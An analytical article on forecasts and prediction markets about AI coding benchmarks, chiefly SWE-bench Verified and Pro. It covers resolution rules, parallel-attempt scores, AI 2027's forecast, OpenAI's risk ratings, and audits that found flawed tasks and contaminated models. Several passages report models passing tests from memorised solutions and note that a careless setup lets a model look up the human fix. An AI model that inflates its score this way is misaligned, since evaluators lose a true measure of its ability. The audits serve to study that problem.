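AI Digest collected its forecasts from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, mainly from people who followed it on X or read its newsletter. Epoch AI describes the 421 respondents as fairly junior. About three quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so the group was inclined to expect fast progress.

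When the survey opened, the record on SWE-bench Verified was 55%. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 88%, a gain of 33 points, but AI Digest resolved the question at 80.9%, a gain of about 26. Strong forecasters also overestimated the score. Jonas Vollmer of the AI Futures Project came tenth out of 413 in the survey overall, but this was his worst question relative to other forecasters because his forecast was too high.

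Epoch AI looked for the cause in the written explanations that some respondents gave for their forecasts. One argument was that fixing bugs suits reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Another was that AI companies were tuning their models to this benchmark, which Anthropic often put first in its announcements. Respondents also expected scores to follow the usual pattern for a benchmark, rising slowly, then steeply, then levelling off near the maximum. They took the record to be 72%, placed it in the steep phase and forecast close to 90%.

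Epoch AI thinks these arguments were broadly right and finds it slightly puzzling that scores did not get closer to 90%. Faulty tasks are unlikely to explain the gap, since they probably make up no more than a tenth of the set. Epoch AI suggests that models still fell short on some problems, or that the miss was chance, and advises forecasters as a group not to change their views much in response. That advice seems fair for an error of seven points, though the 72% that some respondents started from was itself doubtful.

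### Which scores counted

The 72% came from OpenAI's reported score of 71.7% for o3, a reasoning model it announced in December 2024 while the survey was open. AI Digest later refused to count the score because it was pass@5, and the survey, like Manifold's copy, did not allow using the hidden tests to choose which attempt counts. Five attempts can make a large difference, since a model that solves a task in 30% of its attempts has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five (1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83).

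The best score that did count at the end of December was 62.2%. A respondent who expected a further gain of 16 points would have forecast about 88% if they started from 71.7%, but about 78%, slightly below the actual result, if they started from 62.2%. It is unclear how many people reasoned this way. Epoch AI reports that AI Digest updated the survey's reference figures several weeks after the launch and that some respondents with lower forecasts still started from 55%, so respondents did not all use the same starting score.

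The full rules are in Manifold's copy of the question. A system qualifies if it works under realistic conditions and has no systematic unfair advantage over human programmers, such as internet access when the humans had none. Its computing also may not cost more than the wages of a person doing the same task equally well.

This limit is generous for a single attempt. If a task takes an engineer half an hour at $80 an hour, the limit allows $40 of computing. Vals AI paid $1.29 per task in 2026, and at that price a system could make about thirty attempts. The limit therefore matters mostly for systems that make many attempts and choose one, and developers who report such scores don't always disclose the number of attempts.

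Anthropic reported scores of this kind for several of its Claude models, alongside ordinary scores. For these, the model made several attempts in parallel and a separate scoring model chose which to submit. The table gives both kinds of score for leading models of 2025. The figures come from the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), from two forum posts and their comments, *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (2025) and *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), and from a personal web page, *SWE-Bench Progression Timeline*.

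| Month in 2025 | Model | One attempt | Parallel attempts, one chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.3% | 70.3% |
| May | Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7% | 80.2% |
| August | Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.5% | |
| August | GPT-5 (477 tasks) | 74.9% | |
| September | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | 82% |
| November | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 77.9% | |
| November | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | |

AI Digest's answer matches the single-attempt score of Claude Opus 4.5. Two months earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 82% with parallel attempts. AI Digest's argument against o3's score does not fully apply to that result, because Anthropic's scoring model chose among the attempts without using the hidden tests, and an engineer can also write several fixes and submit the most promising. AI Digest may have excluded the 82% because it accepted only single attempts, or because outsiders could not check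 the cost. Either reason is defensible, and excluding the score changed the answer by only about one point.

The choice of scaffold made a larger difference. When the SWE-bench team ran the models with the same simple setup, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8%, according to a chart on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. AI Digest's rules allowed any scaffold, so the higher figure was the right one for its question. A survey question based on the SWE-bench team's runs would have resolved about four points lower.

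The last rule, on contamination, was that AI Digest would adjust or disqualify a score if there was evidence that training on the benchmark's tasks had substantially raised it. AI Digest seems never to have done so, since 80.9% is the developer's unadjusted figure.

In July 2025, before AI Digest resolved the question, a commenter on *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* pointed to a paper, *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, which argued that models were partly remembering solutions. But OpenAI did not publish its audit, which found that models had trained on solutions, until February 2026, after the question had been resolved.

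The rule would have been hard to apply even with the audit. Adjusting a score requires estimating how many tasks the model would have failed if it had never seen the solutions, and the rules gave no method for this. Disqualification is simpler, but the tasks had been public since 2023 and every leading model may have trained on some of them. Disqualifying every leading model would have left the question without an answer. The rule would have been more useful if it had named a fallback, such as the best score on tasks newer than the model's training data.

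### Markets and smaller groups

In October 2025, traders on Manifold's copy of the question, which was to resolve the same way as AI Digest's, put a 59% chance on a best score of 75–85%, 31% on 85–90% and 5% on anything higher. The 75–85% range was correct. The traders had nine more months of evidence than the survey's respondents, including a long stretch early in the year when the leaderboard hardly changed.

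The wide ranges also made disputes less likely to affect how the market resolved. The SWE-bench team's 76.8%, AI Digest's 80.9% and the 82% with parallel attempts all fall between 75% and 85%. One trader had expected the best score to be above 90% if 3% of tasks were faulty and below 90% if 7% were, but scores stayed too low for the share of faulty tasks to matter.

Manifold's other market on the subject, *Top SWE-Bench Verified score in 2025?*, used official announcements by companies and research institutions instead of AI Digest. It required a single model or system and not "an ensemble of different approaches". It is unclear whether this ruled out Anthropic's parallel attempts, which came from one model but needed a second one to choose between them. One of the market's ranges ended at 84% and the next began at 85%, so a best score of 84.5% would have had no range, although the rules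 called for scores with a decimal place. Neither problem affected the answer, because 80.9% and 82% are both in the range from 70% to 84%.

This market also had a fallback clause, which was never used. If nobody reported a new score during 2025, the market would resolve to the last known score of 2024, about 62.2%. If developers had all moved to another benchmark in January, traders who bet on a score below 70% would have been paid even though models had kept improving. Carrying the old score forward guarantees an answer, but a reader can't tell from it whether models failed to improve or nobody measured them.

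The clause also covered only a complete halt in reporting. If developers had stopped reporting in March, the best score from the first three months would have become the answer for the year, which the rules did not mention. AI Digest's question, as copied on Manifold, had no such clause and relied on the organisers' judgement if reporting stopped.

Traders sometimes failed to keep up with existing scores. At one point the range below 70% still had a price of 6%, although a trader on Manifold noted that a system had scored 73.2% on the official leaderboard in May. The year's best score can't go down, so the price should have been close to zero.

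The safest question was about the ranking instead of the score. Manifold's *Best Lab on SWE-Bench Verified EOY 2025* asked which company would report the highest result in an official press release, and it resolved to Anthropic on 31 January 2026. Anthropic had the highest score in the table both with one attempt and with several, so the resolver did not have to choose which kind of score to count.

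Smaller groups on Metaculus gave widely different forecasts. In December 2024, five forecasters on Metaculus' copy of the survey question had a median of 79.8%, about a point too low. In February 2025, ten forecasters on a version run by Harvard's AI Safety Student Team had a median of 94.2%, 13 points too high, and the middle half of their probability lay between 90.5% and 96.9%. With groups this small, the difference may be luck, but the second group was also forecasting a score that faulty tasks might have made impossible to reach.

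### The real-money market that closed early

Manifold had also opened a version of the survey question in which people traded Sweepcash, a currency they could exchange for dollars. Under Manifold's *Sweepstakes FAQ*, its staff could add a Sweepcash market to a user's play-money market. The user still resolved the play-money market, while Manifold resolved the Sweepcash one.

Manifold settled this market on 12 February 2025, more than ten months before the date in the question. It did not choose a winner. Each range received part of the full value of a winning share:

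| Best score | Share of full value |
|---|---|
| 53–60% | 5% |
| 60–70% | 6% |
| 70–75% | 8% |
| 75–85% | 24% |
| 85–90% | 29% |
| 90–100% | 29% |

Manifold was closing its whole sweepstakes business, for reasons unrelated to the benchmark, and left open only markets due to close before 3 March. It told investors in a letter that sweepstakes had been a legally tested way around federal restrictions on election and sports markets, but that regulation and competition had since changed.

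The percentages were presumably the market's prices at the time. If so, traders received what other traders thought their shares were worth. Holders of the correct range, 75–85%, got 24% of its full value, less than holders of either of the two higher ranges, both of which were wrong. The sums were small, since only 15 people had traded. But reading every rule about attempts, computing costs and contamination would not have warned a trader of this, because the risk lay with the platform. The play-money market continued under the same rules.

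### Risk ratings that changed during the year

The same survey had four questions whose target did change, all about OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Under this 2023 policy, the company rated the dangers of its models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, model autonomy, persuasion, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. For each area, respondents gave the probability that OpenAI would report a pre-safeguard rating one level higher by the end of 2025.

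In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the framework with one that tracked biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. By then, OpenAI had rated its research agent, Deep Research, medium for cybersecurity and the model o3-mini medium for autonomy, which settled those two questions. In May, AI Digest announced that the other two would resolve as ambiguous because OpenAI now tracked CBRN differently and no longer tracked persuasion. The final answers listed by Epoch AI differ from that announcement on CBRN.

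| Risk area | Rating needed | Median forecast | AI Digest in May 2025 | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Medium | 60% | Yes | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Medium | 65% | Yes | Yes |
| CBRN | High | 30% | Ambiguous | Yes |
| Persuasion | High | 40% | Ambiguous | N/A |

Epoch AI explains the CBRN result with the old framework's definition of a high rating. A model qualified if it could enable an expert to develop a new kind of threat, or if it could help anyone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, create a CBRN threat. Epoch AI knows of no model that had done the first, but writes that GPT-5.2 "seems to have met this bar" on the second. The AI Futures Project, two of whose researchers had helped write the May announcement, also noted that OpenAI had raised its biological capability level to high.

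This was a form of successor substitution, in which a rating in the new category counted as an answer to a question about the old one. The new category is narrower because it leaves out radiological and nuclear threats. This doesn't undermine a yes answer, because the old definition required only one kind of threat. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon would qualify regardless of what it knew about nuclear ones. A no would have been harder to justify, because a low rating for biology is no evidence about nuclear weapons. In May, AI Digest had no rating that would settle the question, since OpenAI's newest models at the time, o3 and o4-mini, had not reached the high threshold.

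One could object that the question was about what OpenAI would report, not whether a model meets the old definition. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's post quoted OpenAI as expecting that "upcoming AI models will reach High levels in biology", which is weaker and more precautionary than a finding that a model had done so. But the quotation is about future models, so it can't show how OpenAI rated GPT-5.2. Forecasters were understandably unsure. In mid-2025, nine people forecasting on Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024), a copy of the CBRN question, had a median of 40%, with half of them between 25% and 65%.

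Persuasion had no successor. OpenAI said it would address the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on the use of its tools in political campaigns, and investigations of misuse. None of these produces a rating that AI Digest could compare with the old scale, so "N/A" was the only accurate answer. The May announcement did little harm to the survey's respondents because they could no longer change their forecasts. In a market still open for trading, someone might have sold a CBRN position because of it, before the question resolved yes.

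### AI 2027's forecast of 85%

AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress that the AI Futures Project published on 3 April 2025, forecast in a footnote that "mid-2025 agents will score 85%" on SWE-bench Verified. It defined neither "mid-2025" nor the score it took as the current record. In a reply to *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule*, one co-author explained that "mid-2025" was supposed to mean the end of August. The co-author admitted never having made this clear and said that the middle of the period was a natural reading too.

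That post, from mid-July, put the record at 75%. It suggested that if the first milestones were taking twice as long as predicted, the whole scenario might too, which would move self-improving AI from 2027 to 2029. Commenters were less sure, and one noted that successive Claude Sonnet models had gained about 3.5 points a month, a trend that would reach 83% by the end of August. But Anthropic released no new Sonnet model until 29 September, and GPT-5, released in August, scored 74.9%.

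When the AI Futures Project graded its predictions in February 2026, it estimated a "pace of progress" for each quantitative one, where 1 means that events kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. For SWE-bench Verified, it gave a starting score of 72%, a prediction of 85% and a best actual score of 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1, and called the progress "surprisingly slow". Across all its quantitative predictions, the pace was about 0.65.

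A pace is more informative than a miss, because it can be used to revise the rest of the scenario. At 65% of the planned speed, the AI Futures Project calculated, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of within 2027. But the pace depends heavily on the starting score. In the simplest calculation, it is the actual gain divided by the predicted gain:

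| Scores used | Start | Best by end of August | Gain so far | Gain predicted | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's grading | 72% | 74.5% | 2.5 | 13 | 0.19 |
| Official leaderboard | 65.4% | 75.2% | 9.8 | 19.6 | 0.50 |
| Claude with parallel attempts | 70.3% | 80.2% | 9.9 | 14.7 | 0.67 |

The grading's own figures give by far the lowest pace, and they probably mix two kinds of score. The 72% is presumably o3's 71.7%, which AI Digest had refused to count in its survey because it was the best of five attempts, while the 74.5% comes from single attempts. If so, the comparison understates progress, because the later score had to meet a stricter standard. Using either the leaderboard or the parallel attempts throughout avoids this and gives a pace between a half and two thirds, close to the AI Futures Project's figure for its predictions as a whole.

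*Checking in on AI-2027*, from October 2025, included scores that used parallel attempts and judged the forecast much more favourably. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 82% at the end of September, so the forecast was three points too high and about a month early, which the post called "remarkably close". A commenter objected that nobody outside Anthropic knew how many attempts the score had required, that they might cost more than a human programmer, and that the scoring model might work less well on code unlike the benchmark's. The post's author replied that benchmarks measure what a system can do, not what it costs, and that before 2025 no amount of money would have bought such a score.

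The commenter's other objection was stronger. If parallel attempts count at the end, they also have to count at the start, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had 70.3%. On that basis, AI 2027 predicted a gain of about 15 points in five months, or 3 a month, and Claude gained about 12 in six months, or 2 a month. Progress was therefore a third slower than forecast, even with the more generous way of counting. The final score looked close to 85% partly because Claude's score was already most of the way there when the forecast appeared.

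None of this would have mattered if forecasts had been graded only as right or wrong. The best score by the end of August was about 75% with one attempt and about 80% with Anthropic's parallel attempts. OpenAI's coding model codex-1 had reached only 83.9% even on pass@8, which AI Digest would not have accepted.

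## SWE-bench Verified questions still open when OpenAI dropped the benchmark

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would no longer report scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to stop too. Most questions about the best score of 2025 had resolved by then, but others were still open. Manifold's *Will Claude Sonnet 5 exceed 85% on SWE-bench verified?* was about a model Anthropic had not yet released. Another Manifold market asked in which year AI would reach 95%, and Metaculus's question about 90% was also still open. OpenAI's reasons for dropping the benchmark were relevant to all these questions because the reasons concerned how high an honest score could be.

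### The audit of the tasks

Progress on the benchmark had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the tasks, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported.

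The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of these 138 tasks (59.4%). OpenAI described the 82 as "extremely difficult or impossible" even for the most capable model or human.

In 49 of them, the tests were too narrow, meaning they required one particular way of writing the fix. One example comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user had reported that pyreverse, the part of pylint that draws diagrams of programs, ignored type hints (notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds). The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the hidden tests import by name but the user's report does not mention. If an AI system fixes pyreverse correctly but gives its function another name, the tests fail with an import error before checking any diagrams.

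Another 26 tasks had tests that checked for more than the task description asked. In one task from the algebra library SymPy, the developers had fixed three faults in a function in a single pull request. The task describes only one of the faults, but its tests cover all three, so a model that does exactly what the description asks will fail. The other seven flawed tasks had miscellaneous problems.

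All 82 tasks had passed OpenAI's strict screening in 2024. The new count may still be too low, because the reviewers never saw tasks that o3 solved every time. Some of those could also be flawed, and o3 may have memorized their answers.

### Signs that models had seen the solutions

OpenAI first noticed contamination in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them comes from Django, a set of tools for building websites. The task's tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly request. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added such a parameter "around 4.1 or 4.2". Django did add it in 4.1, so the model had evidently been trained on information about later changes to the software it was supposed to repair.

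Thirty-one tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the whole rise in the best score over the previous six months.

To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had each task's description, tests and human-written fix, and up to 15 turns to elicit details that the other model had not been given. A judge model rated each reply for contamination, and in the strongest cases a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. OpenAI then manually reviewed the examples it published.

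All three models had seen at least some of the tasks. GPT-5.2 produced the exact condition added by the human-written fix when given a task's ID and a fragment of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function changed by a fix and quoted a code comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task and the changed lines of code from the ID alone.

This is strong evidence that models had seen the tasks, but weaker evidence that it raised their scores. The fix that Gemini 3 Flash remembered changes the last symbol in two patterns for checking usernames, and a good model could probably have worked it out. Memory helps more with tasks like `edit_only`, where the tests require something the description leaves out. OpenAI wrote that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but it did not say how many tasks were contaminated, so the effect can't be subtracted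 from a score.

Anthropic held the record of 80.9% at the time, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason to criticise the benchmark. But OpenAI's evidence counted against its own model as much as against its competitors' models, and anyone can inspect the flawed tasks because the code is public.

### What the flaws mean for a threshold of 90% or 95%

The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the 500. A system that solved all the others and none of these would score 83.6%, so any higher score requires passing some of the tasks that OpenAI's reviewers judged extremely difficult or impossible.

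Epoch AI earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%, or 25–50 tasks. For each estimate, the table shows how many faulty tasks a system has to pass even if it solves every sound one.

| Threshold | Tasks needed | Faulty tasks among them, by Epoch AI's estimate | By OpenAI's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 425 | 0 | at least 7 |
| 90% | 450 | 0 | at least 32 |
| 95% | 475 | at least 0–25 | at least 57 |

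The estimates differ partly because Epoch AI and OpenAI looked at different tasks. Brand and Denain, who made Epoch AI's estimate, sampled only tasks that five leading systems had all failed, so they missed any flawed task that one of the five had passed by luck or from memory. OpenAI included every task on which a single model was unreliable, which covered more of the benchmark. Its reviewers also found flaws in 59% of the tasks they examined, compared with 35% for Brand and Denain. Epoch AI still gives its old estimate on its page for the benchmark, but now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

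Epoch AI's estimate made 90% an ordinary target and 95% close to the limit. OpenAI's count implied that a system had to pass more than a third of the flawed tasks to reach 90% and about 70% of them to reach 95%. A forecaster who took "extremely difficult or impossible" to mean impossible would have given a system almost no chance of reaching either threshold.

That forecast would have failed within four months. A model can legitimately pass a flawed test if it happens to choose the name or behaviour that the test requires, and OpenAI conceded that some models might think of creating `get_annotation`. o3 may also have solved some of the 82 tasks in many of its 64 runs, since OpenAI selected tasks that o3 did not solve consistently, rather than only tasks it never solved. A model that remembers the human repair can also reproduce the required name or behaviour without guessing.

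In a careless test setup, a model can also look up the answer. Epoch AI cuts off network access and deletes each project's history after the original issue, because that history contains the human solution.

### Scores and reporting after February

The highest scores that developers and outside testers published for 2026 models were far above 84%. Most of the scores listed below come from Anthropic's system cards, which describe the company's tests of its new models.

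| Model | Score on Verified | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6% | Anthropic, from published results |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | Anthropic, 30 June |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | Anthropic, by 9 June |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | Anthropic, by 9 June |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95% | Anthropic, 9 June |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | Anthropic, 9 June |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.0% | Anthropic, 24 July |
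| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% | Vals AI, by 1 September |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 96.4% | Vals AI, by 1 September |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | Vals AI, by 1 September |

Anthropic's 96.0% for Opus 5 seems to be the highest score from a developer, and it corresponds to 20 failures per run. Even if all 20 were on flawed tasks, Opus 5 must have passed at least 62 of the 82 flawed tasks.

Anthropic made the benchmark less prominent before it stopped reporting it. The card of 9 June still listed Verified in its summary of results, with a dash in place of a score for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 left Verified out of the summary and gave the score only in the detailed section on coding. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 did the same in July.

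Both cards still described the 500 tasks as "each verified by human engineers as solvable", months after OpenAI had found otherwise. The Sonnet 5 card also referred readers to a check for memorised solutions described in the Mythos Preview card. On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 no longer included Verified in the heading of its SWE-bench section. Anthropic seems to have dropped the benchmark about six months after OpenAI did.

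Vals AI had also stopped running SWE-bench Verified on new models by then, citing saturation rather than contamination or faulty tests. The top three systems in its results, from three different developers, were within 0.8 points (four tasks) of one another. Opus 5 scored a full point higher in Vals AI's test than in Anthropic's. That difference is larger than its lead over DeepSeek's model, so the ranking at that level depends on who runs the test.

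GPT-5.6 Sol is on Vals AI's list even though OpenAI no longer reports Verified scores. One developer's withdrawal does not by itself end a benchmark, even when that developer helped create it. OpenAI paid for the screening and published the result, but others can still produce scores because the tasks and grading software are public. The SWE-bench website also still offers a leaderboard and a guide to running the standard test. At the $1.29 per task that Vals AI paid for Opus 5, all 500 tasks cost about $650.

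Researchers can also keep using the tasks for other purposes. Two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study of whether project maintainers would accept patches that pass the benchmark's tests.

The withdrawal matters much more to a question that accepts only the developer's own figures, such as Manifold's market on OpenAI's next major model. The market on the leading company relied on official press releases, so a 2026 version of it would have left OpenAI out of the ranking, however well its models did in other people's tests.

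### The market on Claude Sonnet 5

The Sonnet 5 market is due to close on 31 December 2026. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, a trader posted a link to it and asked the market's creator whether the market would resolve N/A or NO if the benchmark were discontinued and Sonnet 5 never received a score. The trader also asked what would happen if a new version, possibly with a new name, changed the scoring significantly.

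The creator replied that the market was about SWE-bench Verified, so a score of 85% on a renamed benchmark would mean NO. Manifold's automatic summary of this reply, which appears among the market's rules, says the same of a benchmark that is "significantly updated".

The ruling barred substituting a successor benchmark, and it came before anyone knew which side it would help, which is the best time to decide. It was also strict, because YES holders would lose if the maintainers renamed a benchmark for reasons unrelated to its difficulty and nobody still ran the old version. The creator did not answer the trader's first question, about what happens if a benchmark keeps its name but nobody runs it on Sonnet 5.

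Traders therefore had to estimate more than how good the model would be. The price should equal the product of these probabilities:

P(YES) = P(release in time) × P(valid score, given release) × P(above 85%, given a valid score)

By a valid score I mean one from the original benchmark.

The price on 9 May was 61%. If traders put the chance of a release in time at 95% and the chance of a valid score at 85%, that price implies a 76% chance that Sonnet 5 would score above 85% if tested. The price alone therefore understates how capable traders expected the model to be.

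One trader, an account marked as a bot, published a calculation of this kind when it bought YES at 36% in mid-March. It put the risk that the benchmark would be renamed or discontinued at 10–15%, and the overall chance of YES at about 45%. Those figures imply a 50–53% chance that Sonnet 5 would pass if neither happened. The bot assumed that discontinuation would mean NO, although the creator had ruled only on a change of name or version. It also wrote that Sonnet 5 was "already at 82.1%", more than three months before Anthropic published the model's system card. The source of that number is unclear.

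The price on Manifold rose to 52% by 19 April and to 61% three weeks later. In those three weeks, the number of traders grew by only one and total trading by 65 units of play money, so the second rise is weak evidence of what people in general believed.

Anthropic's figure of 85.2% for Sonnet 5 is just above the 85% threshold, which suggests a YES resolution. The figure is an average over five trials, or 2,500 task attempts in total, of which about 2,130 succeeded. With 2,125 successes, the score would have been exactly 85%, which does not exceed the threshold. It is unclear whether the creator has resolved the market yet.

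The trader's unanswered question nearly mattered. If Anthropic had released Sonnet 5 in September instead of June, its system card might not have included a Verified score, and Vals AI would not have tested the model. Somebody would have had to pay for a run, and the creator would have had to decide whether to accept a result from someone who might hold shares in the market.

### The market on the year of 95%

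The other market on Manifold offers each year from 2025 to 2032 as an answer and resolves N/A if no system has reached 95% by 1 January 2033. Its prices changed a great deal between December 2025, as Manifold recorded them before the audit, and 9 May 2026:

| Year in which AI first reaches 95% | December 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4% | 1.2% |
| 2026 | 41% | 82% |
| 2027 | 23% | 7% |
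| 2028–2032 combined | 32% | 9.4% |

None of the answers stands for "never". Since traders get their stakes back if the market resolves N/A, they can ignore that possibility when they decide what a share is worth. The price of a year is therefore a conditional probability:

price of 2026 = P(95% first reached in 2026) / P(95% reached before 2033)

This means bad news about the benchmark can raise the price of an early year. Suppose a trader sees a 30% chance that AI reaches 95% in 2026, a 30% chance that it does so in a later year and a 40% chance that it never does. The fair price for 2026 is 30/60, or 50%. If OpenAI's announcement then convinces the trader that hardly anyone will report scores after 2026, the chance for later years might fall to 5%. The fair price for 2026 would rise to 30/35, or 86%, although the trader is no more confident that AI will reach 95% that year.

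The actual rise from 41% to 82% could have come from this effect, from better scores, or from both. Better scores are the simpler explanation if traders already knew about Mythos Preview's score of 93.9%, which was only about five tasks short of the threshold. With eight traders in the market, one well-informed person could have moved the price. In May, 2025 was still priced at 1.2%, although that year's best score had long been known to be about 81%, which suggests that nobody was watching the less likely answers closely.

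Anthropic's scores of 95% and 95.5% on 9 June were apparently the first to reach the threshold. The rules require an average accuracy of at least 95%, which Anthropic's averages over five trials satisfy, and they allow unlimited computing. They are less clear about what counts as evidence. Manifold lists a "peer-reviewed paper on arXiv", although arXiv posts papers without peer review, or an official entry on a public leaderboard "or another credible source". A strict reader might not accept a developer's own document, but results from Vals AI, an outside company, remove that doubt, with three systems above 96% by 1 September.

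Both sources give 2026 as the answer, so the N/A rule should never apply. It is unclear whether the creator has entered that answer. Unlike the AI Digest survey's rules, the market's rules have no exception for contamination, so a pass still counts in full if it depends on a fix the model remembers. The market's background text describes Verified as a set without "ambiguous or unsolvable issues". OpenAI's audit contradicts this, but the error does not change the number required by the rules.

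Metaculus' question about 90% probably has an answer too. In September 2025, Metaculus listed 7 January 2026 as the combined estimate of the question's 15 forecasters. The record was still 80.9% when OpenAI published its audit on 23 February, and Anthropic had reported 93.9% by 9 June. AI therefore passed 90% between seven weeks and five months after the estimated date. The question could have stayed open until 2061, but the benchmark only had to last for under two years to answer it.

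## SWE-bench Pro as the substitute, and the withdrawal of that advice

When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended that developers report SWE-bench Pro until better benchmarks were ready. This made Pro the obvious choice for anyone who wanted to use a newer benchmark to resolve an open question about Verified. OpenAI conceded that Pro was "not perfect", but it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination in Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete human-written fix from memory. A few months later, OpenAI also audited Pro and withdrew the recommendation.

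### Larger tasks in three sets

Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, introduced the benchmark in *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025). The tasks work as in SWE-bench but require larger code changes. The human solutions average 107 lines across four files, and none is shorter than ten lines, whereas 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need only one or two lines. The projects use Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript.

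One task comes from Open Library, which aims to have a web page for every book. Its import tool looks up missing details such as authors and page counts, mainly on Amazon. The AI system has to add Google Books as a source for books not found on Amazon, and to skip a book if Google returns more than one match.

Tests for a feature like this often call new functions by name, which made the `get_annotation` task on Verified unfair. Scale's annotators therefore added a list of requirements to each description and, where necessary, the names the tests use. For Open Library, they specified a function called `stage_from_google_books`. When Deng and colleagues removed these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%.

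The benchmark has 1,865 tasks in three sets:

| Set | Tasks | Where the code comes from | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Tasks and scores are public |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Tasks and scores are private |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 private codebases from start-ups | Tasks are private, scores are public |

The open-source projects have copyleft licences, which oblige anyone who distributes a modified version to share the code on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected this to deter companies from training on the code, but anyone can still download it. The held-out set is a better safeguard, because a public score that rose much faster than the held-out one would suggest that models had learned the public tasks. But outsiders can't make this comparison while Scale keeps the held-out scores private.

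### From 23.3% to 80.3%

The best score on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's post on its second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Some of that rise came from changes in the test conditions.

The first figure is GPT-5's score from September 2025. Deng and colleagues obtained it with medium reasoning, a limit of 50 turns (steps) per task and a budget of $2. With high reasoning and the same limits, GPT-5 scored 25.9%. In a later version of the paper, its score is 41.8%, apparently because Scale had lifted the limits. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the official leaderboard, newer runs have no cost limit and allow 250 turns. More than 18 of the 57 points therefore came from giving the same model more reasoning and looser limits.

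The 80.3% is presumably a developer's own result, since no model on Scale's leaderboard scores above 61.5%. Developers choose the scaffold that suits their model. OpenAI reported 56.4% for GPT-5.2 Codex, which scored 41.0% in Scale's test, according to Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents.

### The second audit

OpenAI's second post appeared after mid-June 2026, though its exact date is unclear. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro from its coding index in mid-June. The recommendation therefore lasted at least sixteen weeks.

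OpenAI began with an automated filter, which examined the descriptions, the tests and models' failed attempts and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. In one review of the flagged tasks, AI agents ran the tests and inspected each project several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. In a second review, five experienced software engineers looked at each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1% of the public set. OpenAI finally estimated that about 30% were broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true number could be higher.

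The post sorts the flaws into four kinds. Verified also had two of them, overly strict tests and descriptions that leave out requirements. The third is a misleading description. For example, The Decoder describes an Open Library task whose instructions call for one space while the hidden test requires two. The fourth is a test with such low coverage that an incomplete solution can pass. The two reviews differed most on this kind, which the engineers chose as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%.

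OpenAI retracted its advice to use SWE-bench Pro and recommended no replacement. It called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write from scratch, because tests from real projects were meant to check one particular change, not every valid way of making it.

The day after OpenAI's recommendation, a forum post titled *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 random Pro tasks, carried out with Claude's help, and urged readers not to switch. A resolver who had waited a day or two before choosing Pro could have read this warning.

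### Why there is no simple ceiling

The best score was already 80.3%, or 587 of the 731 tasks, when OpenAI published its estimate. No system could honestly score above 70% if 30% of the tasks were impossible. By the engineers' count, only 482 tasks are sound, so the system with the best score must have passed at least 105 of the broken ones.

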